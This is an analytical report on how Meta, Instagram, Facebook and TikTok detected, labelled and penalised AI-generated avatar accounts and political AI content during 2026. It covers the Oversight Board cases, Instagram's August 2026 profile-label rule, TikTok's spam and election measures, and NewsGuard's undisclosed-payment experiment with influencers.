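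### What the companies might have found unaided

All three companies could act quickly once a journalist had given them the accounts. PolitiFact's investigation can't measure how many such accounts the companies find on their own, because its reporters could only find accounts that were still online. It also doesn't show what happens when an ordinary user reports a fake soldier through the app.

The companies had some warning. In March, about a month before the removals, Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord* described AI videos of crying soldiers in front of rubble and coffins. On April 7 PolitiFact published a fact-check, *Does this video show a US soldier crying* (Tuquero, 2026), about an AI-generated clip shared on X, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. One post on X had 4.4 million views. Some of the accounts PolitiFact later reported dated from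 around the start of the war, so they could have been posting for about six weeks.

TikTok also said in a filing with California's attorney general that its systems may send videos with many views to human moderators for another check. Either the coffin video, the most popular with 764,000 views, never reached a moderator, or a moderator saw it and left it up.

TikTok's own statistics look much better than that. Grover (2025) reported in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines* that automation takes down over 85 per cent of the content TikTok removes for breaking its rules, and that 99 per cent of that content is removed before anybody reports it. But both figures cover only content that TikTok removed, so if it took down 100 fake soldier videos and missed 1,000, the missed ones would not lower either percentage. The figures can therefore be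 accurate even though PolitiFact found accounts that TikTok had left up.

After TikTok took down the 52 accounts with Iranian women that reporters had named, similar videos kept appearing and spread to Instagram and Facebook, according to ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026). By June, almost all of the accounts in dotNex's female-soldier group had disappeared from TikTok, but dotNex could not tell whether TikTok had removed them or the operators had given up.

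AI soldiers were still common on Facebook in October. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) described an account called America's Honor that had begun posting in July and already had over 113,000 followers, about two-thirds of the combined following of PolitiFact's 11 accounts. In one video, a soldier told viewers not to scroll, imagined his mother's grief if he died, and asked those who still supported veterans to follow him. Facebook had removed seven pages that made much the same appeal about three months before the account started.

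## Instagram's AI labels, from optional to required

On March 10, 2026, five weeks before Facebook removed the seven pages of invented soldiers, Meta's Oversight Board told the company that its system for labelling AI content was inadequate. The decision concerned a fake scene from a war, but avatar accounts exploited the same weakness in the system, which mostly relied on account holders to say when a video was AI-made.

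### The Haifa video

On June 15, 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings and smoke. The text over it read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down", presumably a garbled claim that Iran was destroying the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers and the video got more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). The person who posted it was in the Philippines. Several commenters recognized it as AI-generated.

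Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never prioritized it highly enough for a person to review it. Software had also queued it for outside fact-checkers on the first day, but they never reviewed it because Meta flags more than they can check. One of the users then appealed to the Board. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board had chosen the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

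Meta had three labels it could have used. The ordinary one was "AI info", which Meta's software could add automatically only to still images. The "High Risk" label was for altered content particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, and "High Risk AI" was the version for content made or altered with AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply either High Risk label, after a person had reviewed the post.

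If the uploader didn't declare that a video was made with AI, it was therefore very unlikely to be labeled unless someone at Meta looked into it. This applied to Jessica Foster's first video and to any undeclared video on Instagram or Facebook of an avatar talking to the camera.

The Board ruled that Meta should have put the High Risk AI label on the Haifa video. It found that a system "overly dependent on self-disclosure" and on rare reviews by senior staff could not handle the amount of AI content. In June 2025, the Board had already criticized Meta for failing to label every copy of a probably manipulated audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians discussed rigging an election. It called that failure "incoherent and unjustifiable" (Euronews, 2025).

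In the Haifa case, the Board thought the page that posted the video looked suspicious and asked Meta who was behind it. Meta investigated, found that the page's administrators had broken its rules on engagement abuse and inauthenticity, and disabled three accounts, which also removed the page and the video. Until then the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta programme that lets viewers tip creators.

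The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* concludes that accurate enforcement of the rules on behaviour could have prevented the harm. Whether it would have stopped this video depends on how long the administrators had been breaking the rules, but Meta found the violations as soon as it looked. Action against the page would also have stopped its later posts, while a label would have reached only the viewers of one video.

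### Meta's answers to the Board

The Board made seven nonbinding recommendations. Meta had to respond within 60 days and did so on May 8. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour found most of Meta's answers inadequate.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer of May 8, 2026 |
|---|---|
| A separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | Meta declined. |
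| Quick review of dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners to flag it | Meta said its existing processes already covered this. |
| Content Credentials and invisible watermarks on everything Meta's own AI tools make | Meta reported partial implementation. |
| Content Credentials at scale, where users can see them | Meta reported partial implementation. |
| Stronger tools for detecting AI images, audio and video | Meta reported partial implementation. |
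| Much more frequent use of the High Risk labels | Meta was assessing whether this was feasible. |
| A clear explanation of the penalties for not declaring AI content | Meta was assessing whether this was feasible. |

The last request is the most relevant to avatar accounts, since Meta said in its rules only that there "may be" penalties for leaving off a label. It is also the easiest to meet, because Meta would only need to write down what it already did. Mansour noted that a few of the Board's earlier recommendations had spent more than two years under assessment.

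Some Board members also wanted Meta to stop recommending posts that carried a High Risk AI label, or at least to show them to fewer people. Meta later adopted a different penalty, in which it stops recommending posts and profiles for lacking a label.

### The Magyar case

The Board nearly ruled on an AI video about an election. In April it took up an eight-second Facebook video from November 2025 that appeared to show Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, losing his temper. After 209 users reported the video, Meta sent one of the reports for review, and an automated decision left the video up.

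The Oversight Board closed the case without a ruling on May 12, after the user who had posted the video deleted it, according to an update to the Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). A user can evidently end a case by deleting the post, even after the Board has started deliberating.

Meta told the Board that it had not labelled the video because the video seemed intended as comedy and had appeared "well in advance of a critical event", the election of April 12, 2026, which was 159 days away. Meta does not appear to have published a cut-off, but by the same measure, anything posted in the United States before May 28 would also have been too early for the midterms. That includes all of Jessica Foster's pictures and every video in the New York Times's April article.

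The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026), an association of fact-checking organisations, objected to both reasons in its comment on the case. It argued that the risk to public debate is continuous and that a joke still works with a label. It wanted Meta to label any AI content with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, instead of waiting for a "particularly high risk". The network also identified the man who posted the video as an associate of Megafon, a group of influencers who support Fidesz, the party Magyar was running against.

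Even the broader test would be awkward to apply to an avatar. A deepfake of Magyar can mislead people about what he said, but an invented woman who says she loves Trump misleads them mainly about whether she exists. Meta would have to decide whether her existence is a matter of public importance.

On May 21, the Board selected a case about an apparently AI-made video of a British Labour politician making an offensive remark about refugees. Meta used the comedy argument again in this case. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) says the video would not have merited an AI label.

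### The optional "AI creator" label

In early May, while the Board was still waiting for Meta's answers, Instagram began testing a label for whole accounts. People who mostly posted AI-generated content could switch on an "AI creator" notice, which appeared in their bio and beside their posts in Feed, Reels and Explore. If a post already had an "AI info" label, Instagram showed that instead. The label did not affect how widely Instagram recommended the account, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*.

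A notice for the whole profile suits an avatar account better than a label on single posts, because the deception is about the person and continues across posts. But the notice was voluntary, and the operator of an account such as Emily Hart's had no reason to turn it on.

Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* pointed out that a company that wanted to build trust could require the labels or "even throttle accounts that decline to use them". Instagram took roughly that approach four months later.

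The label's name was also a problem, because "AI creator" could describe either an invented woman or a real photographer who makes pictures with Midjourney. A viewer who saw the label under a picture of Jessica Foster might have concluded that she was a real soldier who used AI.

### The rule of August 31

On August 31, 2026, Instagram changed the label's name to "AI-generated profile" and introduced a penalty for omitting it. The rule applies to profiles that feature a person who "was generated or substantially created with AI", as quoted in Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. Real people who use AI to edit photographs or write captions don't need the label.

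The account holder turns the label on in the profile settings. It appears on the profile and next to each post that doesn't already carry its own AI notice. Accounts with the old label got the new name automatically, and Instagram invited their owners to check whether the label still applied and remove it if it didn't, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Instagram tells AI-generated profiles to label up or lose reach*.

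If Instagram detects an AI-generated person on a profile without the label, it notifies the account holder. The profile may then no longer be eligible to be recommended in Reels, Explore and the suggested part of the feed. The account holder can check its eligibility on the Account Status page.

An account holder can restore a profile's eligibility for recommendations by adding the label or, if the person in the pictures is real, by appealing successfully. Instagram admits that its detection makes mistakes. Profiles that add the label before receiving a notice lose no reach.

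Net Influencer reported that this was the first time Instagram had tied recommendations to whether an account disclosed that its featured person was AI-generated. The change also partly met the Board's request for clear penalties, although Instagram did not present it as a response to the Board. Instagram said it made the change because people dislike finding out that someone they took for human is AI-generated.

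That explanation does not mention politics or the pro-Trump accounts. Press coverage of the change mentioned other kinds of AI persona, including more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men who promoted a dating app called Goose and fictitious doctors who sold supplements. The political avatars may have added to the pressure on Meta, but the company has not said so.

### When enforcement began

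The label was available immediately, but the penalty came later. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reported on September 2 that Meta had told the technology site CNET it would start detecting unlabelled profiles and notifying their owners over the following weeks. Meta does not appear to have announced an exact start date.

The midterms were nine weeks after the announcement. If the detection system took a month to arrive, it ran for about five weeks of the campaign. An operator who got a notice in October could restore the account's reach by changing a setting. Meta has not published how many profiles it notified or restricted in that time, so the rule's effect before the election is unknown.

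The August change did not cover Facebook, which got a matching rule on December 2, a month after the election. Facebook replaced its "AI creator" notice with "AI-generated Page" and began limiting the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without the new notice, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. In the spring, Emily Hart's Facebook account had stayed up weeks longer than her Instagram account, and someone running a similar account in October would still have faced looser rules on Facebook.

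On the same day, both services extended the penalty to single posts. AI-generated images, video and audio now need a label if viewers could reasonably mistake them for real. If Meta detects an unlabeled one, it can stop recommending the post, which may then reach only existing followers. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reported that the change took effect immediately. Cartoons, other clearly stylised work and minor AI edits are exempt.

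The December rule extended the label requirement to photorealistic still images. EconoTimes describes this as an addition to the rules, which suggests that the broader requirement Meta described to the New York Times in April did not yet exist. Sam would now have to label his still pictures of Emily Hart.

Instagram has also started to warn people before they post. If a file contains a signal that AI made it, a notice appears in Instagram or in Edits, Meta's video app, and the user can add the label then, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). The notice should help people who forgot to add the label, but it also shows people who want to deceive which files still contain signals they need to remove.

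### Jessica Foster under the new rule

Suppose Jessica Foster's operator had started her account after the August rule was fully in force.

If the operator had added the label, people would have seen that she was AI-generated when they opened her profile or came across her posts in Reels or Explore. Instagram would have kept recommending the account as before. Some viewers would have lost interest, though nobody knows how many. Many commenters were already saying she was AI, and the account kept growing. Even with the label, the account would still have been subject to other rules, such as those against fake pictures of celebrities and misrepresented identity.

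If Foster's account had no label and Instagram detected it, the operator would have received a notice and lost access to new viewers. Foster gained an average of about 9,600 followers a day, so each week of delay in detection would have added roughly 67,000 followers. Detection in the second week might have kept the account small, but after detection in the fifteenth week, a million followers could still have seen her posts and her link to a subscription site.

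The operator could also have ended the penalty at any time by adding the label. An operator who thinks a label will put people off can therefore leave it out, collect followers until the notice arrives, and then comply. If Instagram restores eligibility promptly, the account misses a few days of recommendations at most. The rule would be a stronger deterrent if a profile that had hidden that its person was AI-generated stayed out of recommendations for a month or two after adding the label.

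Nothing would have changed if Instagram had failed to detect her. Staff could have found her without software, since she had appeared in the Spanish sports press before Fast Company exposed her, but the rule doesn't require anyone to look for such accounts.

Foster was removed in March, but none of these outcomes involves removal. When Instagram removes an account, its pictures, follower list and shop link disappear, whereas an account that loses its recommendation eligibility keeps them. The two penalties may feel much the same to a new spammer with no followers, but losing recommendations is much milder for someone who already has a million followers or has bought an account with that many.

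Removal is also the only one of these measures that addresses coordination between accounts. If the 13 TikTok accounts with the same ungrammatical profile sentence had been on Instagram, they could have kept their reach under this rule by adding the label. Only the rules on spam and inauthentic behaviour could have stopped them.

### How often platforms label AI content

Much depends on how well the platforms detect AI content. The best public evidence comes from Indicator's audits in October 2025 and March 2026. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, used a different method in 2025. It checked top search results for AI imagery posted by ordinary users and counted how much of it had a label.

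| Audit | Sample | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI imagery among top search results on TikTok and Instagram, with only 13 such posts on Instagram | TikTok about half, Instagram 23 per cent |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 169 posts overall, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67 per cent, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14 per cent (15 of 105 images) |

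AI Forensics' Instagram figure is three posts out of 13, far too few to rank Instagram against TikTok confidently. Indicator's figure of 15 out of 105 is more reliable. It also reflects worse on Meta than it first appears to, because it covers images, the type of content Meta's software could label without the user's help.

TikTok did better in the AI Forensics sample than in either of Indicator's tests, probably because some of the ordinary users in the sample had declared their AI content themselves. Indicator was testing how platforms handle AI content that the uploader hasn't declared. In October 2025, TikTok had labelled only AI videos from its own tool, so labelling a third in March was a considerable improvement.

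Results in March depended on the tool that made the file, the platform and the device Indicator used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. YouTube's misses must therefore all have involved files from the other two companies in the test, Meta and YouTube's parent, Google.

These percentages probably overstate how often avatar accounts' posts are labeled, because Indicator used well-known tools and did not try to hide their signals.

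A platform could try to recognise AI content without a signal in the file, but the tools for this are also unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. Indicator had not published another audit of platform labels by early November, so its labelling figures predate YouTube's automatic labels of May and Instagram's rule of August 31.

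A system that is poor at labelling individual posts, the task Indicator tested, could still be decent at flagging profiles, Instagram's task under the August rule. A profile can contain dozens of posts that all show the same face, and a signal in any of them would be a reason to check the rest. If Instagram caught each picture with a probability of 14 per cent, independently of the others, it would catch at least one of Foster's first 20 pictures about 95 per cent of the time. In practice the catches would not be independent, because an operator who uses one tool in one way tends to evade detection every time or not at all.

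### What labels do to belief

There is less evidence on how labels affect the people who see them. Fast Company Middle East cites a 2024 study in which labels on AI-manipulated media reduced belief in the claims presented there. Labels such as "manipulated" or "false" had more effect than labels that only described how the content was made.

Meta's two ordinary labels, "AI info" and "AI-generated profile", are both of the weaker kind because, strictly speaking, they describe a process. Viewers can at least learn from the newer "AI-generated profile" label that the person is artificial. Meta could hardly call an avatar "false" when she has only said that she supports Trump.

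The study is also an imperfect guide because it measured belief in claims. A label might make people doubt a claim such as "Newsom is being pushed to resign", but "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" is closer to a greeting. The worry about avatars was that they made Trump's support look larger than it was. To test that, researchers would have to show people a feed of labelled or unlabelled avatars and then ask how popular they thought Trump was.

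Disclosure did not deter some of Emily Hart's subscribers, the audience of the AI pundits Graphika studied, or commenters on the fake soldiers PolitiFact covered, though some of those viewers may never have noticed a label. AI Forensics found that users' own disclosures on TikTok were often hidden in a long list of hashtags. In Hungary, EFCSN found that creators put the disclosure at the end of a caption, where readers had to tap "see more" to reach it.

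### The argument over labels

EFCSN argued for labels on the grounds that software could add them to millions of posts at almost no extra cost, while fact-checking takes skilled people a lot of time. The network conceded that, as far as it knew, no technology yet detects AI content reliably enough to do this. But there are few alternatives in the United States, where Meta has ended professional fact-checking. In September, Indicator reported that Instagram's crowdsourced notes had covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

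Labelling also means Instagram doesn't have to work out whether the person behind an avatar wants money or votes, which is hard to judge. The notice is accurate either way. An operator who labels an avatar can go on praising Trump to as many people as before, which is consistent with the Oversight Board's position in the Haifa case. The Board insisted that a platform should not restrict content merely because it is AI-generated, or even because it is misleading.

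Critics think this demands too little of the companies. Fast Company Middle East argued that platforms have spent two decades learning to detect copyright violations, nudity and spam, and could build a much clearer warning about AI-generated people if they had an incentive to. In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková (2026) followed a case of invented health advice on Facebook in Czechia and saw a broader move from removing content to labelling it, which leaves users to judge more of it themselves. The August rule fits that pattern because it gives deceptive accounts a way to stay on Instagram.

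Enforcement was also in doubt. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, noted that Meta's services were full of fake veterans and faith healers when the company announced the December rules, and that some Meta staff had called its push towards automated moderation a "mess". Meta disputes that and says AI has helped.

Stricter detection will also flag more real people. A woman who uses heavy filters could lose her recommendations because Instagram's software classifies her as AI-generated, and she would then have to appeal. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expected the December change to produce more such errors. The rule could also make undetected avatars more convincing than they were before, because people who are used to seeing "AI-generated profile" on invented women may assume that a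 woman without the label is real.

On balance, the August rule was an improvement, because operators who hid their use of AI could now lose access to new viewers. But a label shows only that the face is artificial. People who investigated the pro-Trump accounts also wanted to know who ran them and whether one operator ran many of them, and an operator can comply with Instagram's rule without revealing either.

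## TikTok's spam detection and election measures

In July 2026, a month before Instagram changed its label rule, TikTok announced that it would test better ways to find whole accounts that exist to post AI-generated spam, including political spam. This measure came closer to addressing the problem of mass-produced avatars.

### The July announcement

TikTok made the announcement at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to the news site Khusoko. It said it would test improvements in "the coming weeks" to its detection of "accounts dedicated to posting AI-generated spam" on topics where such spam could harm public trust or well-being. TikTok named politics and current events, financial advice and medical content, according to the near-complete text of the announcement in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*. TikTok also published a guide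 to using AI responsibly and joined the committee that steers Content Credentials.

TikTok complained that spam "crowds out original creators", a commercial concern that isn't specific to political content. Donatas Smailys, who runs the creator marketplace Billo, thought this was TikTok's real concern. He argued in TechRadar's *TikTok says AI-generated spam ‘crowds out original creators’* that AI content performs badly and hurts TikTok's advertising business. Smailys has a financial interest in this view because he earns his living from human creators. But if he is right, TikTok has the least reason to act against AI accounts that people like watching, which would include the most popular pro-Trump avatars.

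### Judging an account instead of a video

A reviewer who sees only one clip of a woman at a racetrack saying she loves God, America and Trump has little to object to. The clip has no AI label, but it looks like an ordinary supporter's post if the reviewer can't tell that she is artificial. The rest of the account may reveal more, as it did with the avatar whose hair and eyes changed colour over 37 videos.

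The best evidence against the spring accounts is their shared faces and captions, which someone can notice only by comparing accounts. TikTok said its test was aimed at accounts, but did not say whether the software would compare them. For mass-produced avatars, such comparisons are probably more useful than checking each account separately.

In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, said reviewing posts one at a time is weak because people who spread disinformation can "just keep tweaking the post a little bit" and some versions will get through. With an AI generator, each new version costs very little. Small changes can defeat software that looks for copies of a known video, but they do less to hide that one account has posted 40 versions of it.

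Some violations of TikTok's rules aren't visible in an account's videos. Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, studied TikTok accounts that posted misleading AI content and noted that their operators were also breaking the spam rules by running several accounts. Selling an account breaks TikTok's terms of service, regardless of what the account has posted.

AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated content almost exclusively. Together they had more than 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views, or about 120 posts and 12.7 million views per account. Some that specialised in content TikTok prohibits stayed up for months. The paper's examples were sexualised images, fake medical advice and racist material rather than political avatars, but the number of posts matters in the same way for both. If TikTok removes one video from an account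 like this, the operator still has more than a hundred others and all the followers.

TikTok might not count an account as "dedicated" to political spam if it mixes political clips with other topics or advertisements, as some of the spring accounts did. Operators could add other topics to avoid the new system. New accounts are also hard to judge because they have little history.

### What TikTok left out

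Southern pointed out that TikTok had not said which accounts would qualify or what would happen to them, and had not given a firm start date. TikTok could use its existing penalties. It can ban people who try to bypass its systems, along with any new accounts they create, and remove fake likes and followers, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*. It can also keep an account's posts out of the For You feed.

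The appropriate penalty depends on how often the software is wrong, and TikTok did not give an error rate. Suppose the software checks ten million accounts, of which 10,000 are AI spam, and it catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 9,000 spam accounts and almost 100,000 legitimate ones. Banning them all would be reckless, but the software could still help TikTok choose which accounts a person should review.

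These numbers are invented, but TikTok's published figures show that it makes mistakes. Between January and March 2026 it removed 184 million videos worldwide and later restored 8.8 million, or 4.8 per cent, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok releases Q1 2026 community guidelines enforcement report*. The restored videos include only the errors TikTok found on a second look, across every kind of violation. The rate for political AI spam could be higher, since satirists and genuine campaigners also make videos with AI.

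It is also unclear whether the test covered the United States, where the joint venture handles moderation. The July announcement came from the global company. Khusoko quotes the company's head of AI policy and says a new in-app guide to AI was for users in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. The joint venture may have adopted the new detection software, but does not appear to have said so. TikTok does not seem to have confirmed that the test began or published any results.

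### The midterm plan of October 5

The joint venture published its own plan for the midterms 29 days before the vote, on October 5. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the plan's four aims: protecting systems and user data, detecting deceptive behaviour, providing reliable information, and securing the accounts of governments and politicians.

TikTok said it would increase its monitoring of coordinated influence operations, misleading AI content and false information. A US Election Mission Control Center would identify emerging risks, coordinate investigations and respond to threats. TikTok also opened an in-app Election Center with authoritative information about the election, and promised extra safeguards for elected officials' accounts.

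The commitment to monitoring is the part most relevant to AI avatar accounts. The other measures would have made little difference to them. Oracle reviews all new code before it reaches American users, for example, but the people behind the avatars could post videos and collect followers without tampering with the code. An Election Center can correct factual errors such as a false polling date, but it can't correct an avatar's praise for Trump in the same way.

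Even the monitoring might have missed the spring accounts, which TikTok had classified as spam. If the Mission Control Center applied the same test in October, it would have referred a similar group to the spam team, unless the videos also counted as misleading AI content. Hutchinson's account of the plan doesn't mention the spam test TikTok announced in July.

TikTok also announced the plan later than it had in previous elections. Before the 2022 midterms, the company announced an Elections Center and a crackdown on paid political posts by influencers in mid-August, as Botros (2022) reported in Fortune. For the 2024 election, it shared its plan in January and added to it in September, according to Loftus (2024) in *Continuing to protect the integrity of TikTok through the US elections*. The change of ownership may explain the delay, and staff could have been working on the election long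 before the announcement. But a network that started in August had two months to build an audience before TikTok said publicly what it would watch for.

The joint venture does not appear to have reported what the Mission Control Center caught. It published its regular statistics for January to March in July and those for April to June in late October. At that pace, figures for the last weeks of the campaign would arrive around April 2027, and they would probably be totals for all spam and fake accounts, with no separate figure for the election.

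Outsiders had few ways to check TikTok's measures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) assessed TikTok, Meta, YouTube and other platforms twelve days before the election. It found that they gave researchers little or no access to the AI systems in their services, including those used for content moderation. Any access was voluntary, whereas in the European Union approved researchers have a legal right to data from large platforms.

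### The totals in proportion

In its July announcement, TikTok said it had removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026 and that more than three billion videos had been labelled as AI-generated. The joint venture later published much smaller removal figures for the United States.

The worldwide count of fake accounts also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) give the totals for the two preceding quarters.

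| What TikTok counted | Period | Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts removed | July to September 2025 | Worldwide | 118.6 million |
| Fake accounts removed | October to December 2025 | Worldwide | 147.7 million |
| Fake accounts removed | January to March 2026 | Worldwide | 86.3 million |
| Fake accounts removed | April to June 2026 | United States | 14.6 million |
| Spam accounts blocked before creation | April to June 2026 | United States | 64.8 million |
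| Videos labelled as AI-generated | All years to July 2026 | No country given | Over 3 billion |

The table's winter and spring figures for fake account removals are not comparable. The 86.3 million removed in winter is TikTok's worldwide total, while the 14.6 million removed in spring covers only the United States and comes from the joint venture, which has issued its own reports since it took over. It is unclear whether the worldwide total for early 2026 still includes American accounts after January 22. If it doesn't, their exclusion could explain some of the 42 per cent drop from the previous quarter.

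Spammers may also have made fewer accounts, or TikTok may have become worse at finding them. The totals fit any of these explanations. The American figures, which rose sharply from the first quarter to the second, are also ambiguous. Hutchinson suggested that either spammers were paying more attention to TikTok or its detection was improving.

Like TikTok's removal percentages, these totals cover only what TikTok caught, so they don't show what share of fake accounts it missed. To find out, TikTok could take a random sample of the accounts still online, have people examine them closely and publish the share that turned out to be fake. It could do the same for accounts that post mostly about politics.

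Most of the accounts in these totals probably had little in common with the avatars, since many fake accounts exist only to follow or like other accounts. The joint venture also removed 781.4 million fake followers between April and June. The Times had found 304 accounts, and the joint venture removed that many fake accounts about every three minutes, on average, during that quarter.

TikTok reported that the 184 million videos it removed in early 2026 were about 0.5 per cent of everything people uploaded, which implies around 37 billion uploads in three months. The three billion AI labels it had ever applied would cover about 8 per cent of that quarter's uploads. Nobody outside TikTok knows how many of those uploads were AI-generated, so this doesn't show that TikTok labelled too few.

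The total also combines labels that creators added with those that TikTok added after reading Content Credentials or its own invisible watermark. TikTok did not publish separate figures. The number of videos TikTok labelled after the creator failed to do so would be the useful figure for avatar accounts.

The Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* reports that 2.1 per cent of the videos TikTok removed in the first quarter fell under edited media or AI-generated content. That is about 3.9 million videos, far more than the pro-Trump avatars could have posted. TikTok was evidently enforcing its AI rules on a large scale in the same months that the Times was finding unlabelled avatars.

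### NewsGuard's offer to human influencers

In October, NewsGuard, the company that had studied the Hungarian election accounts, tested TikTok's ban on paid political promotion with real people who had established audiences, rather than AI avatars. It invented a consulting firm called R&H Strategies and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering them $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video in support of a congressional candidate, with a campaign to suit each influencer's politics. The offer had one condition: "we ask that you not disclose that the video is paid content".

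Twenty-one of the 60 said they were interested and did not object to the condition, according to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026). Five refused and two asked questions about it. NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews, in which nine influencers or their representatives confirmed they would post the message and hide the payment. Talent managers gave three of the nine confirmations, and one manager later disputed that the conversations amounted to accepting a deal. NewsGuard revealed the deception before anyone made a video or received money.

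The full title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) says that 35 per cent of TikTok influencers "agree" to boost candidates without disclosure, which is a generous reading of the result. Of the 60 influencers in the sample, 35 per cent replied with interest to an email, but only nine (15 per cent) confirmed by telephone. Some of the others might have agreed if NewsGuard had called them, or backed out when they saw a contract. The sample is also small, so even if NewsGuard had picked the influencers at random, the true share who would show interest could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost half.

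The experiment still shows that a campaign willing to break TikTok's rule could easily find influencers to help. Those with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most receptive. But Heather Overstreet, a conservative from Missouri with 73,200 followers, challenged the offer. She told the supposed consultants that they were "technically not allowed to do that", cited her state's disclosure requirements and later posted a recording of the call on TikTok.

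Campaigns did pay influencers. The Daily Wire's *Your favorite internet personalities may be bought and paid for by politicians*, a conservative outlet's summary of New York Times reporting, says Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid 12 influencers a combined $139,500. One of them, the TikTok creator Avery Cyrus, received $25,000 for a single post. Several posts supporting Porter lacked the disclosure that California requires. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) notes that the state also investigated undisclosed posts by influencers Tom Steyer's campaign had paid, but closed the case without fines.

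NewsGuard's experiment did not test whether TikTok would have caught anyone, because nobody posted a video, but it does show why detection would be difficult. NewsGuard sent the offers by email, and the payments would also have taken place outside the app. It had also asked for content in each influencer's "usual voice and style". Software that searches for repeated captions might catch the spring avatars, but it would find nothing to match here. Linzer and her co-authors mention creators who posted oddly similar messages in support of a Senate candidate in Kentucky, so some campaigns are less careful.

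Someone who wants to hide a political message takes a risk by approaching human influencers, who can refuse or, like Overstreet, publish the offer. Human influencers also cost more than avatars. Zuhair Lakhani of Doublespeed estimated that an avatar post costs $1 to $3, so the $2,000 that NewsGuard offered for one video would pay for about 670 to 2,000 avatar clips. But an influencer already has an audience that knows them, while the operator of a new avatar has to build one, and TikTok may remove the account first.

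## Networks found between September and November 2026

Two investigations documented political videos with real faces that had already reached millions of people, whereas no influencer had posted a video for NewsGuard's invented consultants. Semafor published the first on September 2, 2026, about actors whom a YouTube business had hired to read scripts attacking Democrats. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal published the second on November 12, about TikTok and Instagram accounts that used influencers' stolen faces to inflame a trade war between Canada and the United States. The companies had tightened their rules with invented people in mind, and both cases test how those rules apply to videos with real faces.

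### The business behind the "ghost creators"

In one of the actors' videos, a middle-aged man called William sits at his kitchen table and says that Taylor Swift has set off a "celebrity exodus" from New York. The video quickly drew more than 474,000 views. Tani identified William as Frank George, an actor who has also advertised joint massage cream and a meat thermometer. George said the videos were "paid ads" and that he got the work through a broker and didn't know who was paying. If he was paid the $26 offered in one casting notice, his fee for the Swift video was about 5.5 cents per thousand views.

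The host called Omar was Kareem M. Maize, who sells his services as a spokesman on the freelance site Fiverr. Maize, who was in Pennsylvania, admitted telling "white lies" about living in New York or Canada. He said the channels were his own and expressed his views as a "libertarian socialist", which is hard to reconcile with videos attacking Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

Caleb Chan, whose companies recruited the actors, had started with stock tips rather than politics. He then promoted Virelox, a company he said he had co-founded. It set up batches of new channels for clients and paid "ghost creators" to read the scripts. Chan said he used AI to create an average of two channels a day. He named the AI startup Cluely as a customer and said customers paid up to 95 per cent less per thousand views than they would for ordinary social media advertising.

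Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?* notes that some marketers have used such hired presenters for years. Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* describes at least a dozen TikTok accounts that existed only to promote an app called Tea and did not disclose that the campaign was paid. Chan instead used hired presenters for political news and, by his account, published it himself rather than for a client.

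Some of Chan's figures look inflated. He claimed 2,500 videos a week and "billions of views every month". Even two billion views a month would average about 185,000 per video, not far below the 250,000 that Tani reports for some of the political channels' successful videos. Riddance AI's count of 45 million views for the political network is more credible because it doesn't rely on Chan's claims.

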